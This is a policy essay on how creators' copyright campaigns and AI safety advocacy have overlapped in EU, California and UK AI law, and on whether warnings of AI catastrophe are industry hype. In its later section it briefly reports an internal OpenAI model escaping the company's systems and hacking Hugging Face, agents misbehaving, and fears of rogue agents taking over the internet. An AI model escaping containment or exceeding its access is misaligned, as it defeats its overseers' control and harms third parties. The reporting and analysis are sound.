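The EU's AI Act comes closest to such a law. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The policy matters because rights holders can opt out of the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining, which lawyers widely think covers AI training, according to Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025). But rights holders need some way to tell whether a developer respected their choice.

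Article 55 applies only to the few providers whose models pose "systemic risk". They have to test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice to help companies comply with Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the template for summarizing training data is mandatory. The code has "three separately authored chapters", according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chapters on transparency and copyright cover Article 53, and the chapter on safety and security covers Article 55.

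The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the EU code of practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta declined to sign. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it complies with the copyright and transparency rules. A company with no systemic-risk model can leave out the safety chapter, so companies can sign up to either the safety or the copyright commitments without the other.

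xAI's choice shows how little the two groups' demands depend on each other. The company accepted European terms on testing dangerous models, refused the copyright terms, and five months later sued California over a summary of its training data. For safety advocates it was a partly cooperative developer, and for rights holders it was one of the worst.

There is no sign that rights holders and AI safety advocates negotiated together. Both could take part in the drafting, but different working groups handled their issues. The chairs of three working groups led the work on the safety chapter, according to a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI. Another group handled transparency and copyright.

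In March 2025, several lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act warned that the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI greatly weakened the requirement to test for systemic risks (Fortune, 2025). Days later, major rights holders complained that the draft "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" to authors and performers. The two groups could easily have written a joint protest, since both thought the drafters had been too lenient with the same companies, but they protested separately. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, later criticised both the narrow definition of systemic risk and the weak protection of creators' rights.

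On July 30, 2025, rights holders condemned the final package of the code, the Commission's guidelines and the training-summary template. According to PPC Land's *European creators reject AI Act implementation measures*, 39 organisations representing authors, performers, publishers and producers backed the statement. The text, published by European Visual Artists (2025), called the result "not a balanced compromise". CEATL, the European literary translators' federation, published the coalition's request that the Commission revisit the package and enforce Article 53 "in a meaningful way".

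The coalition's complaints were about intellectual property, and it probably did not object to the safety chapter. But reopening the package could have given developers another chance to weaken that chapter. The Commission confirmed the code within two days, so safety advocates never had to decide whether to oppose the rights holders.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on August 24. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions under Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

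The Office ran two inquiries, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which drew on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge. In one, the Office asked some of the most advanced developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. In the other, it asked about copyright at more than 30 companies that had not published the training summary or had not answered earlier, informal questions on the subject. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one, and then a fine.

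In November the Commission followed up its safety inquiry by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). There seems to have been no fine yet under either article, and no comparable follow-up on copyright has become public.

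Safety advocates want the Commission to be tougher. Uuk describes an open letter from the organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They asked EU leaders to enforce the AI Act and the code in full, up to removing models from the market. Uuk names no creators' organisation among them. A year earlier, the rights holders had asked for stricter enforcement of Article 53 while trying to get the code rewritten.

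One request in the letter would help both groups. The signatories wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies declare about themselves, because the strictest duties depend on those declarations. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) makes a related complaint about safety documents: developers don't have to disclose how they decided what counts as safe or when to stop testing. Orr has the same complaint about data summaries, which may show what a developer collected but not why. An official with enough access to check a company's test results might also be able to check whether its training summary is true. Neither group appears to have made this argument on the other's behalf.

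### Trade secrets and untraceable works

Developers object to training-data laws mainly because they want to keep their methods secret. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also argued that the law unconstitutionally forces it to speak.

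The trade-secret argument against AB 2013 is weak because the law asks for a general description of the training data, and developers already publish some information about their data in documents about their models. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

The argument is stronger against AB 412. Each reply would cover only one owner's works, but a large publisher, or an agent acting for thousands of authors, could learn a good deal about what a developer had chosen to use. It is unclear how much a competitor would gain from this, since most developers collect data from much the same websites.

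Developers also say they often can't identify the works in their training data. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013* (2025) explains that models draw on many sources, some of unclear origin, and that a company using somebody else's dataset may have no practical way to check its licences. The Bartz case supports both sides, since the lawyers could list the books from two of the pirate libraries but not from the third, which was too badly labelled.

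AB 412 reduced some of the difficulty by requiring only a good-faith search, with digital fingerprints where appropriate. Bauer-Kahan also removed what she called "prescriptive technical language", according to a hearing transcript from CalMatters. An owner would not have had to send the developer a copy of her work in a form it could train on. This is a sensible protection, but it left a problem, because it is hard to search for a painting with only a registration number. The developer could have asked for other information it reasonably needed, such as a fingerprint or perhaps a small image.

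Some of the other objections to AB 412 were poor. Opponents warned that anyone who posts a comment on a web page owns a copyright in it and could sue, but the bill covered only registered works. They also said that AB 2013 made the bill unnecessary. The committee's staff replied that under AB 2013 an artist still has to sue to find out whether a developer used a particular work, and few artists can afford to. The staff were less sure whether federal copyright law would override the bill. They thought the bill probably did not create a right equivalent to copyright, but they could not predict whether a court would find that it obstructed Congress's purposes.

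### Defending AB 2013 together

Creators and safety advocates did work together against xAI's appeal. On July 22, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and 28 organisations and scholars asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold AB 2013 in *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). The signatories included four groups that work on AI safety: Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Secure AI Project and the Alliance for Secure AI. Russell also signed, as did David Atkinson of the Future of Life Institute in a personal capacity. NAVA, the voice actors' association, was the only creators' organisation to sign. SAG-AFTRA and the Concept Art Association, which had sponsored AB 412 with NAVA, did not.

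The signatories compared the summary to the list of ingredients on a food label. They defended it mostly as a matter of consumer protection, public health, child safety and privacy, and mentioned that creative workers care whether developers pay for training data. xAI had claimed that the law would be economically devastating. The signatories replied that the company had recently been worth $250 billion and had already published its summary. xAI had put the summary in the same document as its safety framework for frontier models.

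Safety groups had a reason to defend the law that was largely unrelated to training data. The signatories told the court that its reasoning would "shape the constitutional landscape for AI governance". If the First Amendment protects developers from having to describe their data, a company could argue that it also protects them from having to publish a safety framework, as SB 53 requires. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) had recommended following the case for its constitutional arguments, even though the law was modest.

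Each group gave up little by joining the brief, and none had to support a demand it disliked. NAVA had also signed the June letter against the Great American AI Act, so it sided publicly with safety groups twice in two months. Its members have no studio contract as broad as SAG-AFTRA's to rely on when a legislature or court overturns a state law.

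## Britain's copyright campaign and its delayed AI bill

British creators also wanted AI companies to disclose their training data, and for part of 2025 that demand was tied to a promised law on frontier AI. The Labour government that took office in 2024 had planned a short bill on the most powerful models. In June 2025, news outlets reported that ministers would instead write a broad AI bill that also covered copyright. By December 2026 they had introduced neither bill. The copyright dispute probably caused some of the frontier bill's delay, but ministers had already postponed that bill before they combined it with copyright, and they did not revive it after separating the two.

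### The opt-out proposal

The government opened a consultation on copyright and AI on December 17, 2024. It offered four options, which it later listed in the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

- leave the law alone
- require a licence in all cases
- create a broad exception for data mining, the analysis of large collections of works by computer
- create the same exception but let owners opt out, and make developers more open about what they use.

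Ministers preferred the last option. It would have brought Britain roughly into line with the EU, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). A developer training a model in Britain generally needs permission to copy someone's work, but the proposal would have allowed copying unless the owner objected.

The creative industries objected that there was no agreed technical standard for opting out. A photographer can put a notice on her own website, but her pictures may also appear on hundreds of sites she doesn't control.

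The government received 11,520 responses, and most rejected its preferred option. Many of them copied or adapted template letters, so the total reflects how well the creative industries had organised as much as how many people had thought through the options. But some AI developers and researchers disliked the proposal too, because it was stricter than the law in rival countries.

### Kidron's amendments

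While the consultation was open, campaigners turned to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. It covered matters such as digital identity checks and a register of underground pipes and cables, and originally contained nothing on AI or copyright. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, proposed adding a requirement that AI developers disclose the works they used.

Peers, the members of the unelected House of Lords, can amend a bill, but both Houses have to agree on the same text. The bill therefore went back and forth between them, which is called ping-pong. Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms ‘ping pong’ continues* describes the early rounds.

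| 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | The government removes Kidron's first amendments in a Commons committee |
| May 22 | MPs, who have already removed similar amendments twice, reject a version requiring ministers to write disclosure rules |
| June 2 | Peers ask for less: a ministerial statement on copyright infringement and a draft bill |
| June 3 | MPs reject this too |
| June 4 | Peers insist on it |
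| June 10 | MPs reject it again but offer earlier and fuller reports |
| June 11 | Peers give way |

The Commons' formal reason for rejecting the May version was that it would cost public money, over which the Commons has the final say. In the debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, also objected that the amendment gave ministers powers without specifying how to use them and included no means of enforcement. He wanted "a comprehensive solution in legislation" once creators and AI companies had found common ground. The chair of the Commons culture committee replied that a later law would come too late for many creative workers.

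Kyle also said he regretted that the consultation and the bill had "collided", and he accepted that an opt-out would not bring the two sides together after all.

By June, Kidron was asking only for a draft bill, and ministers would not promise one. Ministers also had strong procedural leverage, because the whole data bill would fall if each House kept insisting on its own position. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), a minister warns peers that this would be "unprecedented". Chris Bryant, another minister, told MPs that losing the bill would also endanger Britain's data agreement with the EU.

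Kidron had already promised to accept whatever the Commons decided. That was proper for an unelected peer, and the bill contained much that her supporters wanted. But her promise meant that ministers could refuse her without losing the bill.

Parliament agreed the final text on June 11, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025). The Act requires no disclosure from AI developers and leaves copyright law unchanged. It gave the government six months to publish a progress statement and nine months to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI. Bryant had shortened the second deadline from 12 months to nine. He also added enforcement and models trained overseas to the subjects the report had to cover.

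### The frontier bill is postponed

Labour's election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. Kyle said in 2024 that the government would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law and "require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data", according to an opinion piece in PoliticsHome. The government's AI institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, would also have vetted new models. Ministers could have legislated for all of this without deciding who owns training data.

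The first known delays had little to do with copyright. In early 2025, Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that ministers feared a backlash from the new Trump administration. It relied on Labour sources who had spoken to The Guardian and disagreed about how far the work had got. One said there were still "no hard proposals", while another suggested that officials had prepared a bill before Christmas but that ministers worried it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. If the second source was right, the bill was ready at about the time the copyright consultation opened.

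The plan for a joint bill became public during the last days of ping-pong. *UK delays AI bill at pivotal moment* (Hockley, 2025) cited reports that ministers wanted a "comprehensive" bill with copyright rules for AI companies, which would not be ready until the summer of 2026. The timing suggests that one motive was to offer peers a larger bill later in return for dropping a disclosure rule. On June 10, Bryant still refused to commit to a timetable, so ministers were asking peers to trust a plan that the government would not formally announce.

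The clearest official link between the copyright talks and the delay came on November 17, 2025, when a peer who chairs the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society asked whether the talks would lead to a bill the following year. A minister answered that it would be "premature to decide the nature or timing of legislation" before the talks finished, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). The original question was about AI legislation generally, but this exchange was about copyright, so the minister may not have meant that a frontier bill had to wait as well.

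Liz Kendall, who replaced Kyle in September, soon abandoned the plan for a joint bill, about six months after it became known. On December 3, an MP on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025) inquiry asked her whether an AI bill was coming. Kendall said she was thinking more about separate measures for particular problems than about "a big all-encompassing Bill".

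### No law on either subject

In its copyright report of March 18, 2026, the government said that a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", but it did not rule out every exception for AI training. It found no consensus on a replacement and said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that a reform would work. It proposed to develop best practice on disclosure with industry and said it would consider a new right over digital replicas.

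Two months later, the government announced 37 bills for the new parliamentary session in the King's Speech, but no plans for AI regulation or for copyright and AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026).

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan argued against passing a frontier AI bill. He said that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

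Breese (2026) asked lawyers about this in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, and John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer can lawfully train on its own material or material it has licensed. One that copies without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners, but probably not prosecution.

A larger problem for Narayan's argument is that the most advanced models British people use mostly come from companies that train them abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim over training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. British copyright law could therefore keep a frontier developer out of the country without protecting anybody in Britain from its model. The government itself had written in March that most training was likely to take place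 wherever the law was most permissive.

The creators had kept existing copyright law intact, and a minister was now citing that law as a reason not to regulate dangerous models. This should worry safety advocates who see strict copyright as a useful way to slow AI.

By October 12, Narayan was more open to new laws. In a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In mid-October the government also proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based.

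MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted much more. Their report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, lists ten gaps in British law, none of them about copyright. They include the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models and to stop a dangerous system, and the lack of compulsory incident reports.

On November 30, Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Less than a week later, his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). In early December 2026, Britain had no separate frontier AI bill, and the proposed clause was the closest thing to one.

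### How far copyright was to blame

Copyright can explain why ministers did not introduce a frontier bill in the second half of 2025, when they reportedly meant to cover both in one bill. It does not explain the earlier delays, which the press attributed to Washington and to fears about investment, or what happened after Kendall dropped the joint bill. If copyright had been the main obstacle, ministers could have returned to the short bill then, or in March 2026 at the latest, when they put copyright reform aside. Reynolds's objection a year later was again about Britain's relations with foreign AI companies.

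The delay may still have done lasting damage. Kyle had publicly promised a frontier bill and warned that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", but he had left the job by the time the joint plan collapsed. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes how Burnham then spread responsibility for technology across government. A short bill introduced in the summer of 2025 would at least have had a committed minister. But Kyle had already had almost a year to introduce one, so the joint plan probably took away only a modest chance of success.

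### Two campaigns in one Parliament

Both causes had many supporters in Parliament. More than 100 MPs and peers joined calls for urgent regulation of frontier AI, according to the consultancy SEC Newgate, and Kidron's supporters repeatedly defeated the government in the Lords over copyright. It is unclear whether the organisations behind the two campaigns coordinated, or how much they helped each other.

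The Conservative peer Lord Holmes made a case for legislating on both frontier AI and copyright. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026), he noted that ministers had suggested they might need laws on each, and he criticised them for treating the two subjects separately. In a Lords debate that June, he asked for a single AI bill to serve "citizens, creatives, consumers, innovators and investors".

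During the May 2025 debate, an MP from Kyle's party suggested that transparency should be a condition of all AI development, "not a matter for copyright to handle". This was close to a demand that creators and safety advocates could have shared, because such a rule might have covered safety tests as well as books and songs. Kyle agreed that transparency was essential, but discussed only what it would do for creators.

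The creators' lobby persuaded ministers to drop a policy they had openly preferred, and people who favour joining the two issues can argue that a frontier bill with the same backers would have been harder to ignore. However, the lobby succeeded at stopping a change, and when it wanted a new law, it could not get even a promise of a draft bill. Stopping the opt-out was enough to preserve creators' existing rights, but safety advocates have no comparable law to preserve and need Parliament to pass one.

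A joint bill might also have turned the lobby against the safety measures. The bill would have had to include some settlement on copyright, and if that contained an exception creators disliked, they would have tried to defeat or delay the whole bill. Safety advocates would then have had to choose between supporting their own measures and siding with their allies.

The case for keeping copyright and AI safety separate is stronger. Fifteen months after the consultation opened, the government still could not find copyright terms that both creators and AI companies would accept, and a joint bill would have had to wait until it did. Creators could have supported a short frontier AI bill without adding copyright to it, as the American actors' union did with SB 1047. That would have avoided the delay over copyright, but ministers would still have feared losing access to American models.

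## Whether warnings of catastrophe are industry hype

Creators could back a short bill on frontier AI without adding copyright to it, but they would first have to believe the danger is real. Many hear talk of human extinction as advertising by the companies that copied their work. Even the comedian Adam Conover, who supported SB 1047, thought much of it was marketing. The complaint usually combines three claims, any of which a person can accept without the others: that the warnings make AI products look powerful, that they draw attention and law away from harms AI already causes, and that they lead to rules that suit the largest companies.

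### Warnings as advertising

Brian Merchant, a journalist who writes about technology and labour, argued in a 2023 Los Angeles Times column that AI companies want people to be afraid, because no business wants to be without a product that might upend the world. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang wrote that he thought technology executives who imagined a machine pursuing one goal regardless of the consequences were describing their own companies.

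The writer Richard Seymour developed the advertising claim furthest in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrowed the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". In Seymour's view, the warnings also give a company an excuse to keep building, namely that worse people will develop the technology if conscientious people don't. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, more bluntly described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic".

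Some evidence supports the claim that warnings of catastrophe are industry hype. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on AI's dangers in January, Fortune (2026) called it as much "a novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy, and reported that the company's focus on safety had helped it win large corporate customers. But Fortune attributed this to precautions against catastrophe also making models more reliable. Those customers were paying for a product that does what they ask, so their business doesn't quite show that frightening warnings sell AI.

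The usual reply is that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computing's Turing Award for work on deep learning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about the danger, and Bengio also took up campaigning. LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. Amodei was already discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

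Some employees have also risked or given up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions too. Tenbarge notes that Coxon had reportedly worked there for only about six weeks, so he presumably hadn't yet earned most of that money, which makes the sacrifice less impressive. But he had worked at OpenAI before that, so he knew the industry better than his short time at Anthropic suggests.

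The companies' own conduct is better evidence that the warnings are not just advertising. The Hill reported that in 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". A company that saw such warnings as good advertising would have little reason to stop its staff from giving them. Some people who profit from AI also object to the publicity. In June 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, answered critics who accused him of "doom marketing". The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) names Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use, as one of those critics.

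All this makes it hard to believe that the warnings are a deliberate trick, but Seymour does not say they are. He accepts that Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger, who put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, mean what they say. His argument is about the warnings' effect, and a sincere warning could still attract investors. Alexander's evidence does not address that argument, which is also much harder to test.

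Seymour has a separate reason for thinking the warnings are false. He argues that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat does, and that people who worry about "misaligned goals" have mistaken a regular pattern in its output for a cause. This is a fair objection to treating a model as if it had malicious plans, but a weaker objection to the danger itself, because even a thermostat with no goals can let the pipes freeze if it is badly wired.

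### Attention taken from present harms

Critics more often say that talk of extinction crowds out all other concerns. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the researcher Alex Hanna have argued this for years. In 2023 they asked readers of Scientific American to focus on real harm over "end-of-humanity hype", and their publisher promises that their book *The AI Con* will expose the "exploitation and power-grabs" that the hype hides. When Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on existential threats, Bender and Hanna called it part of his "descent into doomerism" in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026). A 2023 editorial in Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, also said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

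Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that it hardly matters whether executives believe their own warnings. Either way, the warnings are "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms", and they came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. This is probably the most persuasive of the three claims for an illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator, because her loss has already happened.

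In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction stories make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data.

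Participants were split into four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, and each read about one topic: AI as a threat to humanity, the harm it does now, or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in quality of writing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

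The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the critics are right, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
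|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | No |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | No |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | Just short |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | No |

Only one of the seven results suggests that warnings of extinction distract people from immediate harms, and it did not recur when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with a larger group. The one clear effect was the opposite, since people who had read about extinction in February also thought AI more capable of ordinary harm. Participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

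This is good evidence about how a few headlines affect the public. It can't show the effects of years of coverage, and it is weak evidence about editors, donors or legislators, who have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms. A critic could therefore accept the experiments and still maintain that a parliament spends too much time on extinction.

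The legislative record does not support this so far. The governors of California and New York both signed the performers' bills before they decided on the safety bills, and Newsom vetoed California's safety bill. The critics' clearest example is the Great American AI Act, which paired federal safety rules with the suspension of California's training-data law. If it had passed, creators would have lost out under a bill promoted for its safety rules. But the main safety groups opposed that draft, and its sponsors had their own reasons to override state law.

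### Rules that suit the largest companies

Alexander thinks the most popular theory is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation for their own benefit. If AI is too dangerous for ordinary firms, the government might allow only a few well-connected ones to build it. Some in the technology industry believe this as firmly as artists do. In July 2026 a group of companies and technologists published a letter defending open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed. The company replied that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", but called for a crackdown on "distillation", the practice of training a model on a rival's output.

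For most of this period the industry fought safety rules, which counts against the theory. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 in 2024, along with most of the technology associations that registered a position. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future with more than $100 million. The political fund's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Technology leaders also lobbied for preemption. Companies that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors would hardly have spent so much to stop them. SB 53 would also do little to keep competitors out, because its main duties apply only to the largest developers.

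Anthropic is a partial exception, since it supported SB 53. But it had also asked Wiener to soften SB 1047, so its record fits a company that prefers mild rules to either strict ones or none. That suggests a more modest version of the capture theory, which I find quite plausible, in which large developers would like a law they helped write, preferably a federal one that replaces the states' laws.

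Creators should use this argument carefully, because it also applies to their own demands. Compulsory licences for training data would favour the companies that can afford them.

### How 2026 changed the argument

Warnings of catastrophe became harder to dismiss as hype in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had got out of the company's systems and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported. Until these disclosures, doubters could say that the danger existed only in thought experiments. In February, for instance, when AI agents on the site Moltbook seemed to be conspiring, Bender and Hanna's newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, dismissed the episode as pure hype.

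Critics can still object to how people describe the Hugging Face hack. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) wrote of models that "broke loose", as if they were animals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that such language can hide the human decisions behind a system. On this reading, the hack was a failure by OpenAI's managers, and talk of rogue AI excuses them. Safety advocates can agree about who was to blame, but they would add that a leading developer that cannot contain its present models should not be trusted with stronger ones.

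On July 28, days after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that 1,134 people signed it on the first day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wanted Washington to back international work on the technology and rules that a deliberate slowdown would require, because competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

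OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That could support a suspicion of regulatory capture. But the letter never mentions extinction, which would be an odd omission if it were meant to advertise how terrifying the technology is.

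That timidity annoyed some safety advocates. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the letter the most important open letter in years, but he reproduced a line-by-line critique by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought it "a far cry from real candor". According to the same post, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI lab.

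The companies' leaders went further on September 12, four days after Coxon announced his resignation. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must pace their work and warning that rogue agents might take over the internet in as little as six months. Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

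Few people outside the companies took this at face value. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, had doubted the industry's sincerity two days before the announcements. Amodei wrote in his essay that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed, so a company could endorse a slowdown on those terms and go on racing.

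Safety advocates could point out that the warnings now had a financial cost. Postponing a share sale is expensive, and Lennard mentions that AI stocks had fallen during the latest round of alarm, though share prices fall for many reasons. The claim that warnings of catastrophe help sell AI therefore looks weaker than it did in 2023.

The claim about regulatory capture looks stronger. When the companies were fighting every bill, safety advocates could answer it by pointing to their lobbying. That answer is no longer enough now that four rivals have endorsed some form of control. Berkowitz thought putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid "a crackdown that's not on its terms". The terms of the bills the companies support will be better evidence of their motives than anything their leaders write.

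In Hollywood's trade press, at least, the events brought the two groups closer on policy. In *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, published in TheWrap, Cheng (2026) found the argument over extinction less useful than asking why nobody was overseeing the companies that build the models, but he called warnings like Coxon's "laudable". A reader with no opinion on extinction could agree with him and support most of what safety advocates want.

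### Safety advocates' doubts about copyright

Some safety advocates have the opposite complaint, that copyright is the distraction. Paying novelists does not make a model safer, and a small organisation that spends a month on training-data law has a month less for testing and incident reports. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum raised a similar objection in 2023 when Remmelt Ellen asked donors to help fund creators' lawsuits. Alexander also sounds slightly impatient in his essay when he describes critics who would rather see newspaper space "spent on plagiarism and water use" than on extinction.

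A more uncomfortable objection is that Ellen's plan could have led donors to be dishonest. They would have paid for copyright cases because the cases might slow AI down, whether or not they cared about copyright. Some may even think that training on published books should be legal. If they said otherwise in public to please their allies, they would be misstating their own reasons, as critics accuse the AI companies of doing. Creators who learned the donors' real reasons would also be entitled to feel used.

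The objection is a good argument against pretending to share an ally's reasons, but it doesn't rule out working together. Soares wanted the AI employees to say plainly what they feared, and safety advocates can do the same by telling a musicians' union that they have no view on royalties but oppose the same bill. Ellen, to his credit, stated his reasons openly. A group hurts its credibility when it adopts its ally's argument as its own, because a journalist who asks a follow-up question will probably notice.

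Nobody seems to have run an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's on whether copyright is a distraction. Safety groups have limited staff time, but joining a brief or signing a letter takes little of it. A campaign for a new copyright law would take much more.

### Wordings both groups have accepted

The two groups have agreed on a few texts, which each side could mostly support for its own reasons. The entertainment figures who backed SB 1047 did so on behalf of everyone, not just artists. Opponents of the Great American AI Act raised both cloned voices and bioweapons in one letter, and defenders of AB 2013 compared its summaries to food labels. Some creators have also signed pledges against superintelligence, a bigger demand than any in these texts.

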